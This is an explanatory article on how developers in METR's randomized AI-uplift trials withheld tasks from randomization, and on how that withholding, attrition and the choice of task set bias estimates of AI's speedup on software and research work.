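# Task withholding by participants in randomized trials of AI research uplift

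## What is an AI uplift trial, and where do participants choose the tasks?

An AI uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how access to AI changes the speed or quality of people's work. Participants do some tasks with AI tools and others without, as assigned at random, and the researchers compare the results. In many of these trials, the researchers choose the tasks. In a few recent trials of software development, each developer lists their own tasks, and the researchers then randomly decide, for each task, whether the developer may use AI.

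The developers know about the coin flip when they write the list, so they can leave off jobs that matter too much to risk or would be miserable to do without AI. This is task withholding, and it means the trial measures AI's effect only on the jobs they were willing to have randomized.

In research on productivity, "uplift" means the effect of access to AI on how fast, or how valuably, people work, compared with the same people working without it. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, list some other uses of the word. The UK's AI Safety Institute has applied it to tests of whether AI helps bad actors do real harm, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because "uplift"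 implies a positive effect, while some trials find that AI makes people worse at a task. The best-known trial of software developers found negative uplift.

Two common measures of speed uplift are the time change, which is the percentage by which AI lengthens or shortens the work, and the speedup factor, which is time without AI divided by time with AI. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 82 with it, the time change is −18% and the speedup factor is 1.22. A factor below 1 is a slowdown. The two measures look similar for small effects but differ widely for large ones (90% less time is a factor of 10). Neither measures the increase in the value of a person's whole output. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, treats that as a separate quantity because people rearrange their work once AI makes some of it faster.

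### Why anyone tracking AI research wants this number

The leading AI companies want AI to do their research and development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use "AI R&D automation" to mean any use of AI to carry out parts of the research pipeline (picking ideas, designing and running experiments, analysing results). They are concerned about a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, perhaps too fast for safety research or human oversight to keep up. Whether such a loop has started, and how strong it is, are empirical questions.

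Benchmarks are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research, because a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems for an AI system working alone, whereas research involves vague goals, long timescales and other people. Chan and colleagues therefore include trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together among their fourteen proposed metrics, but warn that skilled participants are expensive and that the result depends on which tasks the trial includes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and turns to evidence from inside the company.

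Estimates of uplift can affect real decisions. Anthropic watches for a doubling of its overall pace of AI progress attributable to AI. Kwa (2026) notes that this differs from the uplift of an individual researcher, because progress also depends on computing power. By a rough formula that Kwa borrows, doubling the overall pace would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5. An uplift trial can provide evidence only about researcher uplift, but an estimate of half the true value would make a company seem much further from the doubling threshold than it is.

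### METR's early-2025 trial, step by step

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of the AI tools available from February to June 2025, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks. METR told the developers it was running the trial to learn, in particular, when models might greatly speed up AI research and set off a feedback loop.

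The participants worked on large public software projects that they already knew well. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 code contributions to it, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through the same steps.

1. The developer lists real "issues" from the project, meaning bugs to fix, features to add or code to tidy. METR asked for at least ten, adding up to somewhere between 20 and 40 hours of work, and preferred pieces of two hours or less.
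2. For each issue the developer forecasts two times: how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. METR flips a simulated fair coin. If the issue comes up AI-allowed, the developer may use any AI tool, or none. If it comes up AI-disallowed, generative AI is off limits, though ordinary web search is not.
4. The developer does the work, in whatever order suits, usually while recording the screen, and submits the finished change to the project, where another developer typically reviews it.
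5. The developer reports the hours of active work before and after that review. The sum is the outcome.

One task in the trial came from a JavaScript library with a function for splitting text into sentences. When a phrase ended in three exclamation marks, the function returned extra "sentences" containing only punctuation. The developer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the task to the AI-disallowed condition, and the developer finished the fix in 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

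Domenic, who maintains jsdom, a project that imitates a web browser in code, has described taking part in the trial. He chose 19 tasks in advance, each estimated to take two hours or less, and worked on them over about five weeks of weekends. Nine were randomly assigned to allow AI, and the other ten to forbid it. He writes that the screen recording kept him "on", since someone might always be watching.

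The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, which hardly anyone had expected. METR (2026), an update on the research, gives a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a large slowdown.

| | Time change | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
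| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The right-hand column converts the left-hand one. The fourth row is odd because the developers had already done the timed work and still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

The number is now mainly of historical interest because most participants used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models several generations behind those of late 2026. METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably getting more out of AI than developers a year earlier. In its survey of technical workers that spring (METR 2026), the median respondent reported a threefold change in speed. But such surveys rely on the same sort of self-assessment that was wrong in the table above, so the trial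 design still matters.

### How the 19% comes out of the data

Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the effect has to be estimated from averages over different tasks. The crudest method, dividing the mean time of AI-allowed tasks by the mean time of AI-disallowed ones, gives a slowdown of 34%. This is too high because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly bigger. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Randomly assigning 246 tasks can produce a gap of this size by chance.

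Becker and colleagues correct for the gap with a log-linear regression. For each task i, let Tᵢ be the time it took, Fᵢ the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AIᵢ a marker equal to 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The model is

log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

α is a constant, δ captures how closely actual times follow forecast times, and εᵢ is everything else that made the task quick or slow. The main term is β, the change in log time when AI is allowed, for tasks with the same forecast time. Adding β to log time multiplies the time itself by e^β, so the proportional change in time is e^β − 1. A 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

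Accounting for the forecast reduces noise because it predicts difficulty (its correlation with the actual time was 0.59 for AI-disallowed tasks). The developer made the forecast before the coin flip, so the flip cannot have influenced it. Random assignment by the coin flip, rather than the forecast, makes the comparison causal.

The data were noisy. Domenic forecast half an hour for an AI-allowed performance problem that took over four hours, and 20 minutes for an AI-disallowed bug that took six hours. Misses like these went in both directions under both conditions, and they average out only over many tasks. Domenic wondered for a while whether the researchers had been unlucky with his tasks, but decided this was the wrong way to think about it.

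The regression uses the logarithm of task time, so a ten-minute task counts as much as a ten-hour one. If AI helps with some tasks and hinders others, β is an average over the tasks on the developers' lists, so it depends partly on which tasks they choose to list.

### Why let developers write the list?

METR gave participants that much influence partly for the sake of realism. In the trials that Becker and colleagues compare with their own, AI had looked very good on tasks that the researchers invented. Peng and colleagues found that developers were 56% faster with AI, but the task was to write a very basic web server in JavaScript. Few professional developers spend their days on that, and a language model's training data will have included a great many basic web servers. An invented task also comes with all the necessary context written down, whereas a maintainer with five years on a project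 carries much of its context in their head.

Earlier studies in real workplaces had a different problem, how to measure output. They counted lines of code, code submissions or similar units, and found increases of 26% to 55% with AI. But AI can raise all those counts without getting any more done. It may write wordier code that does the same thing, or a developer may split one submission into three. In METR's own trial, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the trial had used lines of code as its measure, it might well have pointed to a speedup.

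Setting the task before randomization reduces this problem. The developer has already committed to fixing a particular bug, so the researchers can measure how long the fix takes and ignore the number of lines. Developers can still do a more thorough job on an issue when AI makes the extra work easier, and some participants said they had, but this method is still much better than counting output. METR could hardly know what work a compiler or a browser emulator needed, so using real tasks set in advance meant having the developers propose them. METR describes having developers choose their own tasks before randomization as the novel part of the study.

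### Three places where selection enters

People can keep work out of the data at three different moments, and the damage depends on the moment.

Developers who rely on AI all day may decline to join a trial, even for good pay, because they don't want to give it up for half of their tasks. The trial would then lack heavy AI users. Becker and colleagues saw no sign of such refusals when they recruited, but raised them as a possibility, and one participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to sign up again for this reason.

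A developer may join a trial but leave certain tasks off the list before randomization. Some are high-stakes tasks, where a delay or failure would seriously harm the project however much AI helps. Developers withhold others because of expected uplift, the time they believe AI would save, which may differ from the time it actually saves. In the early-2025 trial, participants described their tasks as ordinary work but on the small side, largely because METR had asked for small tasks. In the successor trial, METR reports that a substantial share of developers said they were withholding tasks.

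**Attrition** occurs when a developer never finishes a listed task after it has been randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. In the early-2025 trial, three developers left 7 AI-disallowed tasks unfinished, and four left 6 AI-allowed tasks unfinished. Developers also dropped another 24 tasks on purpose, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard.

Withholding and attrition both leave tasks out of the results, but they affect the estimate differently. Suppose a developer has 200 tasks. Half are short and take two hours with or without AI. The other half are long and take eight hours without AI or four with it. Random assignment puts half of each kind in the AI condition and half in the no-AI condition.

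| What the developer does | Mean time, AI-disallowed | Mean time, AI-allowed | Time change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes everything | 5 hours | 3 hours | −40% |
| Withholds the long tasks | 2 hours | 2 hours | 0% |
| Submits everything, abandons long tasks if AI is disallowed | 2 hours | 3 hours | +50% |

In the second row, the estimated effect is zero, which is correct for the tasks she submitted. Both groups contain only short tasks, the coin flips divided them fairly, and AI has no effect on short tasks. But the zero doesn't measure the effect of AI on her work in general.

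The coin flip made the two groups of tasks alike, but she then removed the long tasks from only the AI-disallowed group. As a result, AI appears to make her 50% slower in the third row, although it did not slow her on any task.

METR's regression would handle the third row better than this simple ratio does. If her forecasts were accurate, the regression would compare tasks of similar size, and the false slowdown would shrink to zero, which is the true figure for short tasks. But the regression can adjust only for difficulty that she foresaw. She might abandon tasks that turn out harder than she forecast, and do so more readily when she can't use AI. The remaining AI-disallowed tasks would then tend to be those that were no harder than she forecast, and the forecasts would not reveal this selection.

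Becker and colleagues checked whether developers had been quietly skipping hard AI-disallowed tasks. If they had, the slowdown should be smaller among those who finished all their AI-disallowed tasks. It was 42%, larger than in the full data. Among developers who finished every task, it was 21%. These figures are noisy because the groups are so small, but neither shows the smaller slowdown that skipping would predict. The researchers also asked about the deliberately dropped tasks, reviewed them by hand, and found no link to the random assignment.

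Attrition threatens internal validity, which is whether the difference between the conditions really comes from AI. In discussing internal validity, Kelly and colleagues group attrition with participants' use of AI when they should not. This also happened in METR's trial, where reviewers caught it in 3 of 54 recordings of AI-disallowed work. Refusals to join threaten external validity, which is how far the result carries over to other people, tasks and settings. Paskov and colleagues give the standard example of a recruited sample that differs from the population the decision is about. Withholding tasks also threatens external validity, because it leaves the random assignment intact but narrows the set of tasks to which the result applies.

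Withholding is therefore the milder problem for someone who only wants to know whether AI helps with a certain sort of bug fix. It may be the worse one for someone who wants to know how much AI speeds up research, because the missing tasks are unlikely to resemble the rest. Even in the early-2025 trial, developers had some idea of which tasks suited AI, although their forecasts were far too optimistic overall. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast time saving grew, and it disappeared among the tasks with the largest forecast savings, roughly a third or more. A developer who withholds tasks because of high expected uplift is probably also removing many of the tasks where the real uplift is highest.

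Withholding is also much harder to detect than abandonment. METR had a list of the tasks and their random assignments, so it could count the ones developers never completed. A withheld task was never on the list and only the developer knows about it, so someone has to ask developers to find out how common withholding is.

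## What is the evidence that participants withhold tasks?

Most of the evidence comes from developers' own reports. At least one participant in METR's early-2025 trial left tasks off the list because they feared having to do them without AI. In a second METR trial, which began in August 2025, 30% to 50% of developers told METR they were withholding some tasks. Nobody has counted the withheld tasks, so it is unclear how much work is missing from the results.

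### What developers left out in early 2025

After METR published the results, one of the 16 developers, who works on the code behind the discussion site LessWrong, publicly described which tasks they had left out. They left out tasks that felt important or daunting because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects because small, well-defined tasks were easier to write up for a study, although they thought AI might have sped up the large projects more.

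The developer held back the important and daunting tasks because the coin flip could have barred them from using AI on those tasks. The open-ended projects would have been awkward to submit even if METR had allowed AI on everything, because the developer would have had to say in advance what counted as finished. METR's request for tasks of two hours or less would also have excluded many of these projects.

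The developer gave this account after the slowdown became public, and another commenter suspected them of looking for reasons to dismiss it. The developer had some motive to do so, since the interval METR calculated for them ran from a very large slowdown to a 40% speedup. But they were reporting which tasks they had submitted, which is much easier to get right than how much time AI had saved. The larger weakness is that we can't tell from one person's account how many of the other 15 developers did the same.

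Becker and colleagues discuss unrepresentative tasks in their paper on the trial, but they attribute the problem to the size and type of the work and do not mention developers withholding tasks to avoid randomization. The researchers read the submitted issues and judged them to be normal work for each project, but this check could not detect ordinary tasks that developers had left off the list.

The lists also left out whole types of work, such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which are a large part of some maintainers' jobs. The maintainer of jsdom had mainly responded to other people's contributions in recent years, but he used the trial to work through a backlog of bugs and missing features instead. His 19 tasks were therefore not a sample of his usual work, though nothing suggests that he was avoiding a no-AI assignment.

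Becker and colleagues could not tell whether this led them to overstate or understate AI's benefit. Earlier research suggests that AI does better on well-defined tasks, so a list with many of them might overstate the benefit. But expert developers may be especially fast at such tasks, which would reduce how much AI could help.

Becker and colleagues report reluctance to give up AI from only one participant, the one who was unlikely to sign up again. Developers also had less to lose from a no-AI assignment in early 2025 than they would later. On average they expected AI to cut the time for a task by 24%, which would save about half an hour on a task that takes two hours without AI.

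### The late-2025 trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported on METR's second trial, which used the same basic procedure as the first. The data cover 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories (the online stores that hold a project's code).

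Ten of the developers had taken part in the early-2025 trial. The other 47 were new and came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR paid everyone $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

The tools had also changed since the early-2025 trial, in which most participants used AI inside a code editor and guided it closely. During 2025, more open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task over many steps with little supervision.

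METR (2026) gives separate results for returning and new developers.

| | Developers | Time change | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both groups were faster with AI on average, but both intervals include zero. An outside reanalysis that pooled the two groups found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI. Taken at face value, these effects are small for tools that some participants were by then reluctant to work without.

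METR found that recruiting and keeping developers had become harder because more of them did not want to do half their work without AI. When METR asked one developer from the early-2025 trial to come back, the developer was "torn" between helping to update the data and using AI. METR does not report how many people refused.

When METR surveyed the developers in its trial, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. If all 57 developers answered, that is about 17 to 28 people.

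One developer noticed that they were avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone. They wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared doing too much work without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR also found problems with the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something unrelated while they waited, which made it hard to say how many hours each task had taken. Some produced work of different quality in the two conditions, for example by writing more tests or documentation in one of them. Some also told METR that having agents had led them to attempt more tasks that suited AI. This can make the tasks in the trial differ from a developer's normal workload even if the developer never deliberately withholds any.

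METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a bad proxy for AI's real effect on these developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable", citing developers who declined to join or to include work they expected AI to speed up.

### Stakes and expected uplift

Participants withhold tasks mainly because the stakes are high or because they expect a large uplift from AI, and either motive can occur without the other. An urgent security fix has high stakes even if AI would speed it up by only ten minutes, and participants may expect a large uplift on a tedious rewrite that nobody is waiting for.

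High expected uplift and high stakes reinforce each other as motives for withholding a task. If a task is randomly assigned to be done without AI, the developer's loss is roughly the number of extra hours it will take, multiplied by how much each extra hour matters. Expected uplift determines the number of hours, and higher stakes make each one matter more. A developer who expects AI to make no difference to a task loses nothing by submitting it, however important it is. But if the task is important enough, even a small expected saving may be a reason to withhold it.

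There is fairly good evidence that participants withhold tasks because they expect uplift from AI on them. The developer with the 2-hour and 20-hour issues gives this reason explicitly, and METR reached the same explanation after its surveys and interviews.

In the survey, developers said they did not want to do certain tasks without AI, and METR inferred that the missing tasks had high expected uplift. Developers could also give that answer about tasks that were too important to risk or unpleasant to do by hand, though METR's interpretation is the natural one.

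The unpleasantness of working without AI could matter a good deal. In the early-2025 trial, some developers told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor, even though AI had slowed the group down on average. People may therefore want to use AI for a task because it makes the work easier, even if it doesn't make it faster.

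There is much less evidence that developers withhold tasks because of the stakes. It comes mainly from the LessWrong developer, who mentioned tasks that felt "sufficiently important". That account mixes importance with difficulty, and a daunting task may be one where AI would help a lot. METR's write-up of the late-2025 trial does not report stakes as a separate reason. Some other developers probably considered the stakes, since these were real projects with real users, but there is no estimate of how often.

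High expected uplift does not guarantee high real uplift. In early 2025, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The developer who expected AI to turn 20 hours into two kept those issues out of the trial, so the trial never tested that estimate.

### How much work is missing?

METR counted the developers who said they withheld tasks, but not the tasks themselves, so a developer who held back one issue in 50 counts the same as one who held back nine in ten. METR judges that selection affected a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, but it gives no percentage for the tasks.

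Even a count of withheld tasks could mislead, because those tasks may be unusually long. Suppose 40% of developers withhold a tenth of their tasks and the other 60% withhold none. If every developer has the same number of tasks, 4% of all tasks are missing. If the withheld tasks would take 20 hours each without AI and the others two hours each, that 4% would account for 29% of the hours all the work would take without AI. These numbers are invented, but the survey result is as consistent with them as with a case where hardly any work is missing.

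It is also hard to say how much withholding had grown since the early-2025 trial. METR writes that developers had become more selective, and the testimony suggests the same. But in their discussion of unrepresentative tasks, Becker and colleagues give no percentage for the earlier trial to compare with the 30% to 50%. The two groups also differed, because most developers in the late-2025 trial were new and METR had sought a broader mix of projects.

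### Better AI or lower pay?

METR cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the trials, while AI tools were improving. Either change could have made developers withhold more tasks. METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower pay probably contributed. But it paid everyone in the late-2025 trial the same rate, so it had no comparison group on the old rate.

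A simple model shows how the two causes interact. Suppose a developer will do a task whether or not it is in the trial, and outside the trial would use AI and not be paid. Let T₁ and T₀ be the hours they expect the task to take with and without AI, and let w be the trial's hourly pay. Let c be the cost to them of each extra hour, including their time, the tedium and any harm from delay.

If they submit the task, a fair coin decides whether it takes T₁ or T₀ hours, and they get paid either way. Their average pay is w(T₀ + T₁)/2. The average cost of the extra hours is c(T₀ − T₁)/2, because they have only an even chance of having to work without AI. Submitting the task is worthwhile if the pay exceeds the cost, which means

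c < w × (T₀ + T₁)/(T₀ − T₁).

The right-hand side is the highest hourly cost at which participants would still submit the task. The lower this cost is, the more tasks they will withhold.

| Expected effect of AI on the task | Limit at $150 an hour | Limit at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 24% less time (average forecast in early 2025) | $1,100 | $367 |
| 90% less time (2 hours instead of 20) | $183 | $61 |

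In early 2025, a developer with typical expectations would have submitted almost any task unless an hour's delay cost them more than $1,100. With the 20-hour issue and the lower pay, that limit falls to $61, and many experienced programmers would value an hour of their time at more than that.

The pay cut divides the limit by three, and the rise in expected saving from 24% to 90% divides it by six. But the 90% figure comes from one developer's description of the issues they avoided, and is presumably extreme. If the expected saving had risen only to about 58%, the two effects would be equal, and at 50% the pay cut would matter more. METR's explanation is therefore plausible for tasks where developers expected very large savings from AI, and weaker for the rest.

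Few developers will have done this calculation, and the model leaves out a lot, including the wish to help with research. But it suggests that the 30% to 50% figure is partly a result of METR's budget, and that the same developers with the same tools might well have withheld fewer tasks at $150 an hour.

### Tasks that developers submitted but did not finish

A developer who dislikes a no-AI assignment can also submit the task and then fail to do it. METR tried to prevent this in the early-2025 trial by having developers commit to finishing every task after the coin flip. Developers still left 7 AI-disallowed tasks (about 6% of the tasks in that condition) and 6 AI-allowed tasks (about 4%) unfinished. These counts exclude tasks that developers dropped on purpose, including 5 that were no longer relevant and 3 that someone else had already done.

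Attrition differed more between conditions in the late-2025 trial. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if METR had disallowed AI for it, and one completed none of their AI-disallowed tasks. METR does not report total attrition for each condition, and it considered this problem less severe than the selection of developers and tasks.

If developers mostly abandon the tasks that are slow without AI, work without AI looks faster than it is, and the trial underestimates how much AI helps.

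The developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks provides no information about AI's effect if researchers compare each developer's AI-allowed tasks only with that developer's own AI-disallowed tasks. If they pool all the developers, as in the main analysis of the early-2025 trial, they compare this person's AI-allowed tasks with other people's AI-disallowed ones. That comparison is fair only if this developer's forecasts are about as accurate as everyone else's. Someone who habitually underestimates how long tasks take would make AI look worse, and someone who overestimates would make it look better.

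Rules against attrition may also increase withholding. If developers know they must finish every task they submit, the only sure way to avoid having to do a task without AI is to leave it off the list. A trial with almost no unfinished tasks may therefore have lost many tasks before randomization. The low attrition in early 2025 is reassuring about the listed tasks, but it isn't evidence that developers listed all their tasks.

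### Has anyone repeated the trial since?

METR expected selection to get worse as AI improved and developers came to expect more from it. Judging by its list of research notes, which runs to the end of November 2026, METR has not published another trial of the same kind. The survey from the late-2025 trial is still its most recent measurement of task withholding, and the developers surveyed were using tools that are now about a year old.

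The closest thing to a follow-up is METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. METR gave every participant the same task, speeding up a script for fine-tuning an AI model, and eight hours of active working time. It randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup factor of 1.8. Because METR set the task and everyone had AI, participants had no tasks to withhold and no risk of having to work without AI.

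## Which tasks should an uplift estimate cover?

When participants withhold tasks, a trial can still measure AI's effect on the tasks they submit. That result is biased only relative to the quantity the researchers wanted to estimate, called the estimand, which has to specify a set of tasks as well as an effect. Choosing that set is difficult because people change what they work on once they have AI. If a job takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, a developer might do it only because AI is available, and it isn't obvious that an uplift estimate should count the other 18 hours as saved.

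### Old tasks, new tasks and value

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note on task substitution, distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. METR defines old tasks as the ones a person would do in a typical day before AI was available, such as a working day in 2021. New tasks are the ones the same person would do in a typical day with AI available, including any they do without it.

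For each kind of task, let t₀ be the hours it takes without AI and t₁ the hours it takes with AI. Let x₀ be the number of such tasks the person does in a day without AI, and x₁ the number in a day with it. Adding up over all kinds of task,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Both are speedup factors, and they differ only in the list of tasks. Value uplift is the worth of everything the person produces in a day with AI, divided by the worth of what they would produce in the same hours without it. It lets them do different tasks on the two days. Under assumptions discussed below, the measures always come in the same order:

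uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends her eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request and makes no difference to documents. She still spends half her day on each type of task, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50%.

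METR supposes that the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests). This value is 4 without AI and about 5.66 with it, an increase of 41%.

Value falls between the other two. With AI, she could finish her old tasks in six hours and use the last two to do a third more of everything. If a third more of everything is worth a third more, she gains at least 33%, because she will choose a different mix only if it is better. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, so she could have done two-thirds of them in an eight-hour day. She chose her old tasks instead, so they must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as her new ones, which means her gain is at most 50%.

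The economist Konüs proved the same result about prices in 1924. Measuring inflation by pricing last year's shopping basket at this year's prices overstates the rise in the cost of living, because shoppers switch away from goods that have become more expensive. Pricing this year's basket in both years understates the rise. In an uplift estimate, the hours each task takes replace prices. AI reduces those hours, so using the tasks people did before AI understates the benefit, and using the tasks they do with AI overstates it.

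The gap widens when AI helps much more with some tasks than with others. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer again splits her day evenly between the two. Without AI, she writes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. With AI, she writes four of each.

| Effect of AI on pull requests | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
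|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| Five times as fast | +67% | +124% | +200% |

A company that looked only at new tasks would think AI had tripled this engineer's output, even though her work had become a little over twice as valuable.

Value uplift can be anywhere between the two limits, depending on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates the effect of a fivefold speedup on tasks that took up a tenth of someone's time before AI. If those tasks are useful only in fixed proportion to everything else, output rises by 8.7%, because the rest of the job is no faster and limits output. If they can replace any of the person's other work, the person does nothing else and output rises by 400%.

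### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds him up on things he wouldn't otherwise spend time on, such as fact-checking and literature reviews. He compares this to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, instead of making all cars cheaper. Anyone who now buys a Cadillac has saved a lot of money relative to the old price, but most of these buyers would never have paid that price. METR uses "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it much faster, and that adds much less value than the time saving suggests.

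Whitfill, for example, began building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model could produce a working one at the first attempt. Earlier tools had also made apps easier to build, but not enough for him to bother. Jobs that would once have taken months now took minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

The measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week on experiments, which AI does not speed up. She would also like four small apps, each worth as much to her as three hours of experiments. Each app would take 100 hours to build by hand, so she never builds one. With AI, each takes an hour, so she builds all four and spends the other 36 hours on experiments.

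Her uplift on old tasks is 1, meaning no speedup. Her new week would have taken 436 hours without AI, a speedup factor of 10.9. But the week is worth only as much as 48 hours of experiments, so her value uplift is 1.2. If an app had taken 1,000 hours by hand, the factor for new tasks would be about 101, and her value uplift would still be 1.2. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that the speedup on new tasks can overstate value uplift without limit. They suggest this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity has grown only modestly.

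Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa also argues that such work must be worth something. If AI makes people at most 25 times faster at it, an hour of it with AI produces what would take up to 25 hours by hand. If people choose that hour over an hour of writing important code by hand, each hour of the work done by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of important coding. The argument fails if people do this work because it is fun, which Kwa considers a real possibility.

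### When the order breaks down

The order holds only for people who know how much AI speeds up each task and who choose their tasks to produce as much value as they can. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial did not meet the first condition, because they thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Such mistakes can reverse the order, making uplift lower on new tasks than on old ones. Suppose that AI makes pull requests take 25% longer, but the engineer in the first example believes it makes them faster and switches to writing six pull requests and half a document a day. Her old tasks would take nine hours with AI instead of eight, a factor of 0.89. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 6.5 without it, a factor of 0.81.

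METR gives other reasons why people might not choose the most valuable tasks. They may use AI on a task today to learn how to work with it, and employers find it hard to reward people for the value they produce.

The proof also assumes that value is proportional to the amount of work, so that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. Suppose AI halves the time for every task and the engineer does twice as much of each. Uplift is then 2 on both the old and the new tasks. But if her first four documents answered the most important questions, the next four will add less, so the value of her work will less than double and value uplift will be below both limits.

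According to *Brief #11* of Windfall Trust's newsletter on AI economics, the philosopher Toby Ord criticized the assumptions METR's economists made about utility functions, which assign a value to each mix of tasks. The economists acknowledged that the assumptions were simplifications but said their main conclusion holds under broader ones.

A version of that reply is correct if value uplift is measured in time, as the ratio of how long the engineer takes to produce a given amount of value without AI to how long she takes with it. For the value of her old day, this ratio is at least her uplift on old tasks, because with AI she could repeat those tasks and might find a quicker way to produce the same value. For the value of her new day, the ratio is at most her uplift on new tasks, because without AI she could do those tasks by hand and might find a quicker way. Neither limit requires value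 to be proportional to time worked. That assumption is needed only to make the two ratios equal, so that both limits apply to a single number.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one task. Tamkin and McCrory at Anthropic estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They weighted a fivefold speedup on the requests people sent to Claude by the share of pre-AI work in the matching categories of O\*NET, a database of occupations and their tasks. Because the weights come from pre-AI tasks, the estimate should be too low.

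METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because people may have shifted towards the tasks within each category that AI speeds up most. Someone who translates a paragraph five times faster with Claude may not be five times faster at all the translation they used to do. Windfall Trust finds this unconvincing, arguing that O\*NET's tasks are already narrow and that chatbots can do translation and writing from start to finish. Trials like METR's largely avoid the dispute because they time particular issues instead of categories of work.

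### What withholding does to the task list

METR says in a footnote to its 2026 survey of technical workers that developers in its trials plausibly chose tasks at "prices" somewhere between pre-AI and post-AI ones. Random assignment alone could cause this, because a developer who plans work for the trial knows that about half of it will have to be done without AI. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, its expected time is three hours.

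In the extreme example, the engineer would then list three documents for every pull request, compared with the five she wrote before AI and the one she writes with AI freely available. Each speedup factor below is the total time for a list without AI divided by the total time with it.

| Task list | Documents per pull request | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 1 | 3.00 |
| Planned around the coin flip | 3 | 2.00 |
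| The same, minus two in five pull requests | 5 | 1.67 |
| Old tasks | 5 | 1.67 |

Suppose she withholds two in five of her planned pull requests because she doesn't want to risk having to do them by hand. The list she submits then has the same mix as her old tasks, and the trial gives a factor of 1.67. This is right for old tasks, but too low for value uplift (2.24) and much too low for new tasks (3.00). If she withheld more, the result would be too low for all of these targets.

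Even if she withheld nothing, the trial wouldn't measure value uplift, because her task list has to be final before the coin flip and value uplift depends partly on her doing different tasks when she has AI. The trial would give an estimate of 2.00 if she planned around the coin flip, or 3.00 if she listed everything she would do with AI.

The trial could still give the right number, 2.24, by luck if she started from her full list of new tasks and withheld about 55% of the pull requests. Withholding can therefore bring a result closer to value uplift when the withheld tasks are mostly Cadillac tasks.

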